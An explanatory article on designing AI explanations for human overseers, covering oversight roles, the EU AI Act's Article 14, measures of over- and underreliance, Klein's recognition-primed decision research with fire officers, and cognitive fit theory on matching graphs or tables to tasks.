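# Matching AI explanations to how human overseers make decisions

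## What does a person overseeing an AI do, and what are explanations meant to add?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and intervening so that its errors do not cause harm. The overseer, who may be a radiologist, a loan officer or an air traffic controller, can accept, change or stop what the system produces. Often the system gives her a recommendation, which is a finished answer or course of action for her to accept or reject. Sometimes it adds an explanation, which is information meant to show why it produced the output or whether the output is right. Designers and regulators hope that explanations will help overseers catch errors, though experiments have given mixed results.

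*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, adds two points to the basic definition. First, oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it. Second, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who approves every output without reading it contributes nothing.

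### Three oversight jobs

The most familiar job is approving an AI's outputs one at a time. In a radiology case from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist reads the same images and, if she disagrees with the tool, overrides it and corrects the report. A bleed that both miss can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

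Monitoring a running system is a different kind of work. Air traffic control software can forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and propose routes that avoid them. The controller watches these outputs continuously and steps in when one looks unsafe, for instance when a proposed route resolves one conflict but creates another. She has to decide while the aircraft keep moving. Her supervisor watches the load across several sectors of airspace and can merge or split sectors.

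When a system makes too many decisions for anyone to check each one, overseers review samples afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, gives welfare distribution as an example in its report *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Reviewers check a subset of decided claims for errors and for unequal treatment of different groups, and their findings can be used to change the system. However, the decisions have already taken effect by then, and a claimant who was wrongly refused may never learn of the mistake if their case falls outside the sample. The report therefore recommends sampling more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

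Many workplaces combine these jobs. In another case from Gaube and colleagues, an AI scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician watches how scores shift between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. An explanation of one applicant's score would interest the manager, but the technician needs to see patterns across hundreds of scores.

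### Four conditions, and the one that explanations serve

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Epistemic access**: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions she has and what each would do.
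- **Causal power**: she can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Self-control**: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a very dull shift may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions**: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the other interests at stake.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

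Explanations help with the first condition, epistemic access. In their survey of what helps and hinders oversight, Sterz and colleagues group explanation methods with what-if analyses and log files, and link the group only to that condition. Training can help with all four.

The European Union report describes oversight failures that a better explanation of the algorithm's reasoning would not have fixed, because the overseers lacked power, weren't paying attention, or had been given the wrong goal. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent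 automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The conditions can also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Good information may be partly wasted on an overseer who cannot act on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that interface designers may be unable to stop an ill-intentioned overseer, but that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

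### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

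- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Explanations are mainly relevant to understanding the system and interpreting its output. Sterz and colleagues match both to epistemic access, and they match the override and the stop button to causal power and self-control. They find little in the text that corresponds to fitting intentions. They point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but never its input, although an overseer may need to understand both.

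The law's idea of oversight is narrower than the everyday one. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) report a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden, who stressed that the Act requires someone able to intervene to oversee the system while it is in use. On that reading, reviewing past decisions would not be enough by itself. She added that the Act says little about technical design and leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider.

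As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, and the earlier date applies to it because it falls under Annex III.

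### Five kinds of explanation for one loan

In an invented example, a woman asks a bank for a €12,000 loan. She takes home €2,500 a month. With the new loan, her debt payments would come to €1,000 a month, or 40% of her income. She has also paid one instalment late in the past year. The AI recommends refusal. A loan officer, who has the final say, could see any of the following explanations.

| Kind of explanation | What it shows | What the loan officer sees |
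|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | How much each input counted towards the output | Debt payments: 30 points towards refusal. Late instalment: 15 points towards refusal. Steady income: 10 points towards approval. |
| Rule-based | If-then conditions or a decision tree | If debt payments exceed 35% of income and the applicant has paid late in the past year, refuse. |
| Example-based | Similar cases from the past | Of the five past borrowers most like this applicant, three fell behind on their payments. |
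| Counterfactual | A change to the inputs that would have changed the output | Had she asked for €6,000, the AI would have recommended approval. |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary sentences | "Her income is steady, but the new loan would take her debt payments to a risky level, and she has recently paid late." |

All five are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation would describe how the system weighs income, debts and payment history across all applicants.

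Explanations also differ in where they come from. If the AI is itself a small decision tree, the rule in the table is the model's actual reasoning, and the officer can follow it from top to bottom. More complex models can't be followed this way, so developers use a second method to approximate what the model did. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature-based explanations. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the output. Approximations and fluent written rationales may not be faithful.

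Even a perfectly faithful explanation shows the officer what drove the recommendation, but the right decision depends on whether this applicant would repay, which she still has to judge. The example-based explanation is the most relevant to that judgment because it shows what happened to other borrowers, but it covers only five people, none of whom is the applicant.

### Counting reliance

An overseer can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over a series of cases each becomes a rate:

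- overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs
- appropriate reliance rate = (right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs

An invented example shows why it is useful to distinguish them. An overseer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with recommendations from an AI that is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right one, so the share of decisions she gets right equals her appropriate reliance rate. She first sees only the recommendations, then decides 100 comparable cases with an explanation beside each recommendation.

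| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 97% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 90% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 2 = 81 |

Agreement rises by seven points and accuracy falls by one. The explanation led her to accept three right outputs that she would otherwise have rejected and four wrong ones that she would otherwise have caught. A survey of how much she trusts the AI, or a count of how often she follows it, would show an improvement, but she is now a worse safeguard because 18 errors get past her instead of 14. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) discusses a real example of this pattern, an earlier experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right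 and worsened them when it was wrong.

The result also depends on how good the AI is. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the change in accuracy is

*p* × (fall in the underreliance rate) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in the overreliance rate).

Here that is 0.8 × 0.0375 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. If the same overseer, with the same four rates, works with an AI that is right in 90% of cases, the explanation raises her accuracy from 88.5% to about 89.9%. The explanation now seems to help, but the AI alone would have scored 90%, and she has improved only by interfering less. Accuracy can therefore rise just because an overseer defers more, even if she gets no better at telling good outputs from bad.

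When there are more than two possible answers, people can rely on an AI equally well and still differ in accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an imagined example of two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and they classify the remaining images themselves. Their reliance is equally good, but one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so they end up at 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

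Fok and Weld's more basic objection is that these definitions judge reliance by its outcome. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the AI makes the same recommendation for both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under these definitions, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the human, however the case turns out.

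The two standards can give very different results. Suppose the overseer in the invented example would get 70 of 100 cases right on her own. If all she knows is that the AI gets 80 right, her best strategy is to accept everything. Her overreliance rate is then 100% under outcome grading, but under strategy grading she has done nothing wrong. To get more than 80 right, she has to know something about particular cases. Six of the ten outputs she rejected when she had no explanations were wrong, so she did have such knowledge.

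Strategy grading is fairer to a person who must decide before knowing the result, but it is harder to apply. An experimenter who knows the right answers can grade outcomes by counting the correct ones. To grade a strategy, the experimenter has to estimate how often the AI and the particular overseer would each be right on similar cases. The overseer has to make the same estimate, and if she overrates her own accuracy, she will reject outputs she should accept and still believe her strategy is sound.

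## How do experienced people make decisions under pressure?

The overseer in the invented example did better than blind acceptance because she knew something about particular cases. Experienced people often have this kind of knowledge and can use it within seconds, even when they can't explain it. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how they make decisions in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. It began in the 1980s with interviews with American fire officers.

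### The fireground interviews

Most earlier decision research took place in laboratories, where researchers gave people well-defined choices and compared their answers with a mathematical ideal. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, recalls that by 1989 these experiments had made it fairly clear that people did not list their options, score each one on the same criteria and pick the one with the highest score. It was much less clear what they did instead.

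The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied decisions made at fires, where there is rarely time to score options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers who had at least 12 years of experience, and 23 on average. The US Army, which was interested in decision aids for its own staff, paid for the work.

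Each interview lasted about two hours and usually covered one incident that had been hard to command. The officer first described it from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and went back through it decision by decision, asking what he had known and wanted at each point and what else he could have done.

The interviews covered 32 incidents, 29 of them fires, and identified 156 decision points. A decision point was any moment when the officer could have acted differently, even if he hadn't considered it. The officers seldom felt they had made a decision, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative or ask what a novice might have done wrong.

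| How the officer arrived at an action | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
| Devised an action for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

Klein and colleagues had expected the officers to compare only two options at a time, and they considered even that a radical guess. By their own estimates, the officers made 132 of the 156 decisions in under a minute. When they did compare options, they usually chose based on a single consideration, such as safety or speed.

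Researchers studying other jobs were reaching similar conclusions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacker, and the US Navy became interested in how people decide under stress. The following year about 30 researchers met in Dayton, Ohio, to compare what they had learned from firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and highway engineers. One participant later counted nine models of decision making. According to Klein, the researchers agreed on the main point, that people used experience to categorise a situation quickly and did not generate sets of options to compare.

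### The recognition-primed decision model

In Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, an expert recognises a familiar kind of situation, thinks of one action and checks it by imagining the result. One incident from the interviews shows how this works.

An officer answered a call about a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. He expected burning trash, and he saw no smoke as he walked past the front. In the basement he found the laundry chute in flames, which had already climbed past the ceiling. In the model, recognising a situation like this gives the expert four things together:

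- **Cues**: what to pay attention to, here flames in a vertical shaft.
- **Expectations**: what should happen next. The fire will keep climbing, and water from above should stop it.
- **Goals**: what he can reasonably hope to achieve. The fire looked containable, so he aimed to put it out.
- **A typical action**: send a hose to the second floor and attack the fire from there.

If there is time and some doubt, the expert then runs a mental simulation of how the action would play out in this particular place. If it works, he carries it out, and if it nearly works, he adjusts it. If it fails, he moves on to the next most typical action. He stops at the first option that is good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Fires grow exponentially, so an adequate order now is often better than a perfect one five minutes later.

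Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, sets out three variants of the model. The simplest and probably the most common is a plain match, in which the expert recognises the situation and acts. The order to send a hose to the second floor was an example.

In another variant, the situation is unclear or violates an expectation, and the expert has to work out what is going on, often by building a story that accounts for the facts. The officer at the chute fire soon learned that the flames had passed the third floor. When he inspected the building again, he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front, where there had been none before. He pictured the fire climbing the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall, so his goal changed from putting the fire out to getting people out. He called a second alarm and ordered the new crews to search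 the fourth floor and keep the front stairway clear, although the stairway had hardly mattered to him a few minutes earlier.

In the remaining variant, the decision maker mentally tests an action before taking it. The chute officer didn't have to do this, because the need for more crews was obvious once he understood the fire. Another officer did have to, when he found a semi-conscious woman dangling face down from the supports of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second standard device for the same reasons and couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with one buckle. He considered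 four options in under a minute without comparing any of them with each other.

Satisficing is fast because it leaves options unexamined, but sometimes one of those options is better. In this rescue, the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped out of it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

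The model works only if an expert's first idea is usually good. Klein and three colleagues tested this in 1995 by giving 16 skilled chess players four difficult positions each and recording the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had already marked which moves were acceptable. Klein reports that they approved 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%), but 41 of the 64 first moves (64%). The players' first ideas were therefore far better than chance, but more than a third were moves the grandmasters had not marked as acceptable, which is a good reason for the checking step.

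### Holding and changing a frame

The recognition-primed model does little to explain how people notice that they have misread a situation. Klein and his colleagues later gave a fuller account in their data-frame theory of sensemaking, the effort to understand what is going on, often after a surprise. Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the theory in 2006, according to *Data-Frame Theory*, a short page on Klein's website. A frame is a story, map or other structure that explains the facts someone has and guides the search for more. People fit a frame to the data, but they also interpret the data through that frame, and it affects which facts they notice.

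In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) divide sensemaking into six activities. People elaborate a frame by adding detail to it, and question it when something does not fit. They may then preserve it by explaining the awkward fact away, compare it with rival frames, search for a new one, or reframe, replacing the old frame and reinterpreting the facts in light of the new one. Preserving a frame is sometimes right, since some odd readings are noise. The researchers call it a fixation error when someone explains away one contradiction after another and keeps a frame she should have dropped.

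Another fire illustrates some of this. A captain led his crew into a burning house, found flames in a back room and directed water at them. His frame was an ordinary room fire. The water had less effect than it should have, but he kept the frame, backed off and tried again. Then he noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet. A fire close enough to produce that heat should have been noisy, and the water should have cooled it. He ordered everyone out because his frame no longer worked, even though he had nothing to replace it with. The floor collapsed shortly afterward, and only later did he learn that the main fire had been in the basement.

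The evidence is mixed on whether experts have better methods of sensemaking. Sieck and colleagues gave military information officers and lay people written scenarios based on real incidents, and found that experts and novices went about sensemaking in broadly the same way. The experts made more connections because they knew more about how things work in their field. In a scenario set in Kosovo, Serb students stopped riding a protected bus to college, and daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 10. People with field experience were three to four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped, or who was really making the decision. Only three participants realized that the students' mothers were keeping them at home, and experience made no difference to who did.

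### When intuition deserves trust

An expert can only recognise what she has had the chance to learn. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, might have been expected to reject Klein's work. The two men spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that an intuition deserves trust when it meets two conditions:

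- **A regular environment**: the cues available at the time have a stable relationship to what happens next.
- **A chance to learn it**: the person has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Burning buildings usually show some sign before they collapse, and a fire commander sees many fires and soon learns how each one ended. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular babies found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. By contrast, someone who picks stocks has little to learn from, because prices already reflect any useful public information. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where good bets pay off over time even though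 any one of them may lose.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether an intuition reflects skill or is a lucky guess, because the two feel alike. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even when there is little of it. Skill also varies between tasks within a field. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal.

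A radiologist who regularly learns her patients' eventual diagnoses is well placed to become skilled at reading scans. But she may still be unable to tell when the AI tool is wrong, because she may have read thousands of scans and seen only a handful of the tool's mistakes. A loan officer gets worse feedback, since she learns which of her approved borrowers defaulted but never whether the people she refused would have repaid. Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of a decision that algorithms should take over, because defaults are rare and hard to predict, and a formula at least applies weak evidence consistently. They still want people to supervise the algorithm and watch for changes in its performance or environment, which is closer to reviewing patterns across many decisions than to trusting a hunch about one applicant. They also warn that people tend to become passive once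 an algorithm makes the decisions.

### How well does the model hold up?

The original evidence consists of memories. Most of the incidents had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old, and people are often wrong about why they did something. The captain described his escape from the basement fire ten years after it happened, and Klein and colleagues give two versions of it. In their main text, the crew gets out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the appendix, the captain is still inside looking for a man he believes is missing, and he jumps from a window as the floor collapses. The mix-up may have happened in the writing, but it shows that such accounts can be inaccurate.

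As a precaution, the researchers looked first for signs of deliberate choice and considered other explanations only when they found none. They also picked hard incidents, where deliberation should have been most common. However, nobody formally checked whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. The small share of comparisons also depends on what counts as a decision. The officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 decision points, and they compared options at 16 of those, by one of the two counts that Klein and colleagues give. By that count, when officers thought of an alternative, they weighed it against their first idea more than half the time. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof of the model.

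Later work has strengthened the descriptive claim. Klein summarises studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners in which recognition accounted for 50% to 95% of experienced people's decisions. Some supporting studies did not rely on participants' memories, including one that used videotapes of airline crews handling emergencies in a realistic simulator.

A more serious limitation is that describing how experts decide does not show that they decide well. The fireground study did not grade the officers' choices, but the researchers noticed errors of judgement in some incidents and observed that commanders tend to keep fighting a fire for too long, which looks a lot like preserving a frame. The crew of the Vincennes had some of the most advanced equipment in the Navy and still misidentified an aircraft. If an expert puts a case in the wrong category,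 recognition will supply the wrong cues, goals and action just as quickly, and mental simulation may not help because she will be imagining the wrong situation.

Some decisions call for comparing options. When a tank ruptured and caught fire at an oil pumping station in midwinter, the crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it, so their chiefs were in effect novices. The chiefs argued over what to do, stopped for a whole day to plan, and finally called in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what was needed. Eight of the 18 comparisons in the study come from this fire. Klein suggests that comparison makes sense when people are inexperienced, have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others, have to reconcile different priorities, or need the best answer rather than a workable one. Much AI oversight fits that description. For example, a hiring manager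 who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice has time to think and may well have to give reasons.

### What an expert might want from an AI

Klein and colleagues predicted from the fireground study that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that offered options, or perform worse with them, but would benefit from aids that helped them understand the situation. They had not tested this, and they thought the results might vary with a person's experience and style of thinking. The model suggests that an experienced AI overseer would benefit from three kinds of information.

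A system can help an overseer by showing her cues that she is missing. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander did not know that a much larger wing lay behind the two-storey section he could see. A system that showed him the wing would have changed his view of the fire, and he could probably have worked out for himself what orders to give.

Another is a warning that events are not going as expected. At the same factory, the smoke should have turned whitish within about a minute if the water was reaching the source of the fire. It stayed dark, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An AI could watch for such a sign and report its absence. The captain in the house with the basement fire acted well on such a warning without knowing what was wrong, so the AI might not need to identify the cause.

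Under this model, showing the likely consequences of an action should also help, by supporting mental simulation. The rescuer on the highway might have reconsidered if something had reminded him that a ladder belt is too loose for a slender person without a coat. For an air traffic controller, a display could show where a proposed route would put each aircraft over the next ten minutes, including any new conflict it would create.

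The fireground research did not involve AI, so it doesn't establish how overseers use AI recommendations. The researchers had a category for decisions in which a commander chose from options someone else gave him, but none of the 156 decisions fell into it. An overseer who accepts or rejects recommendations is therefore doing something the research did not observe. She might treat the AI's answer as her own first idea and test it by imagining the result, in which case showing her the consequences should help. Or she might already have an answer, in which case the recommendation would make her compare options, which commanders mostly avoided.

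Researchers have since begun to test such ideas with pilots, and designers use interviews based on Klein's to find out which decisions a system has to support. A fair test would give experienced overseers the same flawed AI and the same amount of time, show some of them recommendations and others cues, warnings or consequences, and count the AI errors each group misses. If the group shown recommendations did just as well, the prediction would be wrong, even if the model accurately describes how people make decisions at a fire.

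## What is cognitive fit, and what is the evidence for it?

Klein's interviews suggest what an experienced overseer might want to know but give little guidance on how a screen should present it. The same warning could appear as a number, a sentence, a chart or a map. Cognitive fit is a match between the way a display presents information and the kind of thinking the task needs. Cognitive fit theory predicts that people solve problems faster and more accurately when they have this match. The theory began in research on business software as an attempt to settle an argument about graphs and tables.

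### The argument over graphs and tables

Researchers had compared graphs with tables for decades without agreeing on which was better. *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach* (Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen, 1998) lists four comparisons published between 1977 and 1988, each with a different result. *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables* (Wilson, Addo and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments from the same period. In one, people tracking a hurricane made better decisions with graphs when time was short, but the format made no difference otherwise. In the other, people scheduling production did better with tables in simple conditions and with graphs in moderately complex ones.

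In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed that the results conflicted because the experiments used different kinds of task. In a symbolic task, people find a precise value, such as the sales figure for the first quarter. In a spatial task, they assess a relationship, such as whether sales grew faster this year than last. Vessey also classed tables as symbolic, because they present separate values, and graphs as spatial, because they show how values relate to each other.

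In Vessey's model, people solving a problem form a mental representation of it, which both the display and the task shape. People get information from a graph mainly by looking and from a table mainly by reading and calculating, and the task also favours one of these processes. If the display and the task favour the same process, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). If they favour different processes, people have to convert one form into the other, which takes time and adds a chance of error.

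Vessey assumed that people weigh accuracy against effort. Bačić and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort in the Context of Decision Timeliness*, point out that someone whose display doesn't match her task may also avoid the conversion by adapting her way of deciding to the display. For example, if she needs an exact figure and has only a graph, she may settle for a rough figure.

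### One bank account, two questions

Vessey and her colleague Dennis Galletta tested the theory with a year of deposits and withdrawals, shown as a table or a graph. These invented figures cover half a year:

| Month | Deposits | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2,140 | 1,860 |
| February | 1,975 | 2,230 |
| March | 2,310 | 1,790 |
| April | 2,060 | 1,585 |
| May | 2,425 | 2,190 |
| June | 1,890 | 2,120 |

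Finding how much a customer withdrew in April is a symbolic task. With a table, a reader can find the row and read off 1,585. With a line graph, the reader would have to find April, pick the right line, read across to the axis and estimate where the point falls between two gridlines, and might answer 1,600.

Finding which of six months had the largest gap between deposits and withdrawals is a spatial task. On a graph, a reader can look for where the two lines are furthest apart. With a table, the reader has to do six subtractions and remember the largest result so far.

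The graph is quicker for the second question, but it may not be more accurate. The gap was 520 in March and 475 in April, and the two would look much the same on a graph. Someone who glances at it may choose April, even though carefully subtracting the numbers in the table gives March.

### What the first experiment found

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, gave such tasks to 128 MBA students in two identical experiments. As the theory predicted, students answered each kind of question faster with the matching format. Accuracy followed the theory only in part. Tables produced more accurate answers to symbolic questions, as predicted, but Wilson and colleagues note that tables also produced more accurate answers to spatial questions, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance.

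Vessey and Galletta also found that matching people's skills to the display and the task helped, but added little compared with matching the display to the task. In their study, the display influenced the students' mental representations more than their understanding of the task did.

Many of the students could tell which format suited which task, but they generally preferred tables to graphs and symbolic problems to spatial ones. Vessey and Galletta concluded that designers should study the task and not simply give managers the displays they ask for. The advice is sensible, but their results suggest that the students' preference for tables was less mistaken than it might seem, since a student who cared more about accuracy than speed had good reason to choose a table for both kinds of question.

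### Harder questions

Another experiment, published by J. H. Coll in 1992, used very similar kinds of question and found that people answered the spatial ones more accurately with graphs. Vessey and Galletta had suspected that their own spatial questions were too simple for a graph to help. Wilson and colleagues tested this by varying how hard the questions were. They showed 36 business students quantities for 12 periods, as a table or a bar chart, and asked four questions about them.

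| Question | With a table | With a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, easy: the quantity in one period | 6.0 seconds, 100% correct | 10.2 seconds, 75% correct |
| Symbolic, hard: the combined quantity in two periods far apart | 24.6 seconds, 86% correct | 20.7 seconds, 86% correct |
| Spatial, easy: the larger of two neighbouring periods | 6.8 seconds, 97% correct | 6.5 seconds, 100% correct |
| Spatial, hard: which of four periods is closest to the midpoint between the highest and lowest | 36.6 seconds, 58% correct | 25.9 seconds, 58% correct |

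The table was clearly better for the easy symbolic question, and people answered the hard spatial question almost 11 seconds faster with the graph. They were also slightly faster with the graph on the hard symbolic question, although the theory predicts that the table should work better there. Overall, the match between format and difficulty explained about 32% of the variation in response time, twice as much as the match between format and question type.

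On speed, these results support the suspicion about simple questions. They do much less to explain the conflict over accuracy, because graph users got the hard spatial question wrong just as often as table users. Each row is also based on a single question, so odd wording could have affected the result.

### Maps that speed people up

Dennis and Carte (1998) extended cognitive fit theory to maps in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*. When a task depended on which areas bordered each other, people with a map made faster and more accurate decisions than people with a table. When the task didn't depend on this, the map users were still faster but less accurate.

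*Fitting Graphical DSS to Task Characteristics* (Dennis and Carte, 1995) had already described experiments of this kind, in which graduate business students chose a site for a fast-food restaurant. In the simpler task they could judge each region separately, and in the harder one they also had to consider the neighbouring regions. In one experiment, 63 students wrote down the data they used. Those with the graphical system tended to use fewer pieces of data and were more likely to record a value as "high" than as an exact number such as 95.

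Vessey's basic model predicts that people given a poorly matched map will lose time converting it into numbers. Dennis and Carte concluded that few of the map users did this, so they saved time but lost accuracy. An experimenter who measured only speed would have recommended the map for both tasks. Maps also generally led to faster problem solving in *The effectiveness of different representations for managerial problem solving*, a 1997 comparison covering three kinds of geographic relationship.

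### Is effort the reason?

According to the theory, fit helps by reducing mental effort, but few researchers had measured effort directly. Bačić and Henry asked 68 students, nearly all undergraduates, to solve financial problems and rate how hard they had worked. On simple problems, the format made no significant difference to the ratings. On complex ones, students reported less effort when the format matched the task, although the difference was less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers used one-sided tests, and this difference would not have reached the usual 5% threshold under two-sided tests.

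Matching the format to the task also raised accuracy on the complex problems, by 24 percentage points for the spatial problem and 21 for the symbolic one. However, students who reported more effort took longer but were no less accurate. Bačić and Henry suggest that two effects that effort ratings can't distinguish may have cancelled out. A mismatch forces people to work harder and make more mistakes, but people who choose to work harder make fewer.

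The review *Decision making with visualizations* (2018) describes an experiment that gives better evidence that a mismatch uses up mental capacity. Participants looked at network diagrams and had to find the two points whose removal would break the most connections. When the layout made these points hard to see, people with less working memory, the capacity to hold and process information in mind, were slower than people with more. When the layout suited the task, the two groups did equally well. Vessey's model would predict this result if converting a display takes up working memory.

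### Can anyone specify fit in advance?

If researchers decide whether a display fits a task only after seeing how well people performed, the theory can explain any result. They can call the task symbolic if people did better with a table, or spatial if people did better with a graph. Vessey's original analysis was open to this suspicion because she was classifying experiments whose results were already known.

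The bank account experiment was a fairer test. Vessey and Galletta made their predictions beforehand, and one of them failed, so the theory does rule out some results. They later suggested that the prediction failed because the spatial questions were too simple. That was a reasonable guess, and later work on harder questions partly supports it, but researchers could explain away almost any failed prediction this way unless they say in advance how hard a question has to be.

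Researchers also don't always agree on which tasks are spatial and which are symbolic. Wilson and colleagues treat "which of these two periods has the larger quantity?" as a spatial question, while Christiaens and colleagues treat comparing two values as symbolic. The two teams would recommend different displays for the same question, and each could cite Vessey. A person can compare two quantities by reading the numbers or by looking at the heights of two bars, so the wording of the question doesn't determine which process she will use.

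Christiaens and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to apply the theory at a chemical plant. They interviewed the managers of three quality control laboratories and identified about 15 types of decision. One manager had to keep track of the analysts' workload, which seemed to require comparing figures in a table. In the interview, he explained that the exact number of analyses didn't matter to him and that he only wanted a quick overview, so the researchers reclassified the task as spatial and chose a graph. They came to doubt whether the theory had made their work easier, since someone who knew that much about a decision could probably choose the right display by common sense.

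Two categories, spatial and symbolic, may also be too few. In *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, Umananth and Vessey (1991) asked people to predict bankruptcies from several financial measures at once. Cartoon faces, whose features represented the measures, led to better judgements than graphs or tables did, and graphs were no better than tables. Adding irrelevant measures significantly worsened judgements made with tables but not those made with faces. Umananth and Vessey argue that this kind of judgement is holistic and that faces let people take in all the measures together, an explanation that goes beyond the two categories. Modern displays are even harder to categorise, since many charts now include exact values and so have properties that the theory assigned to tables, as Samuel, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) point out.

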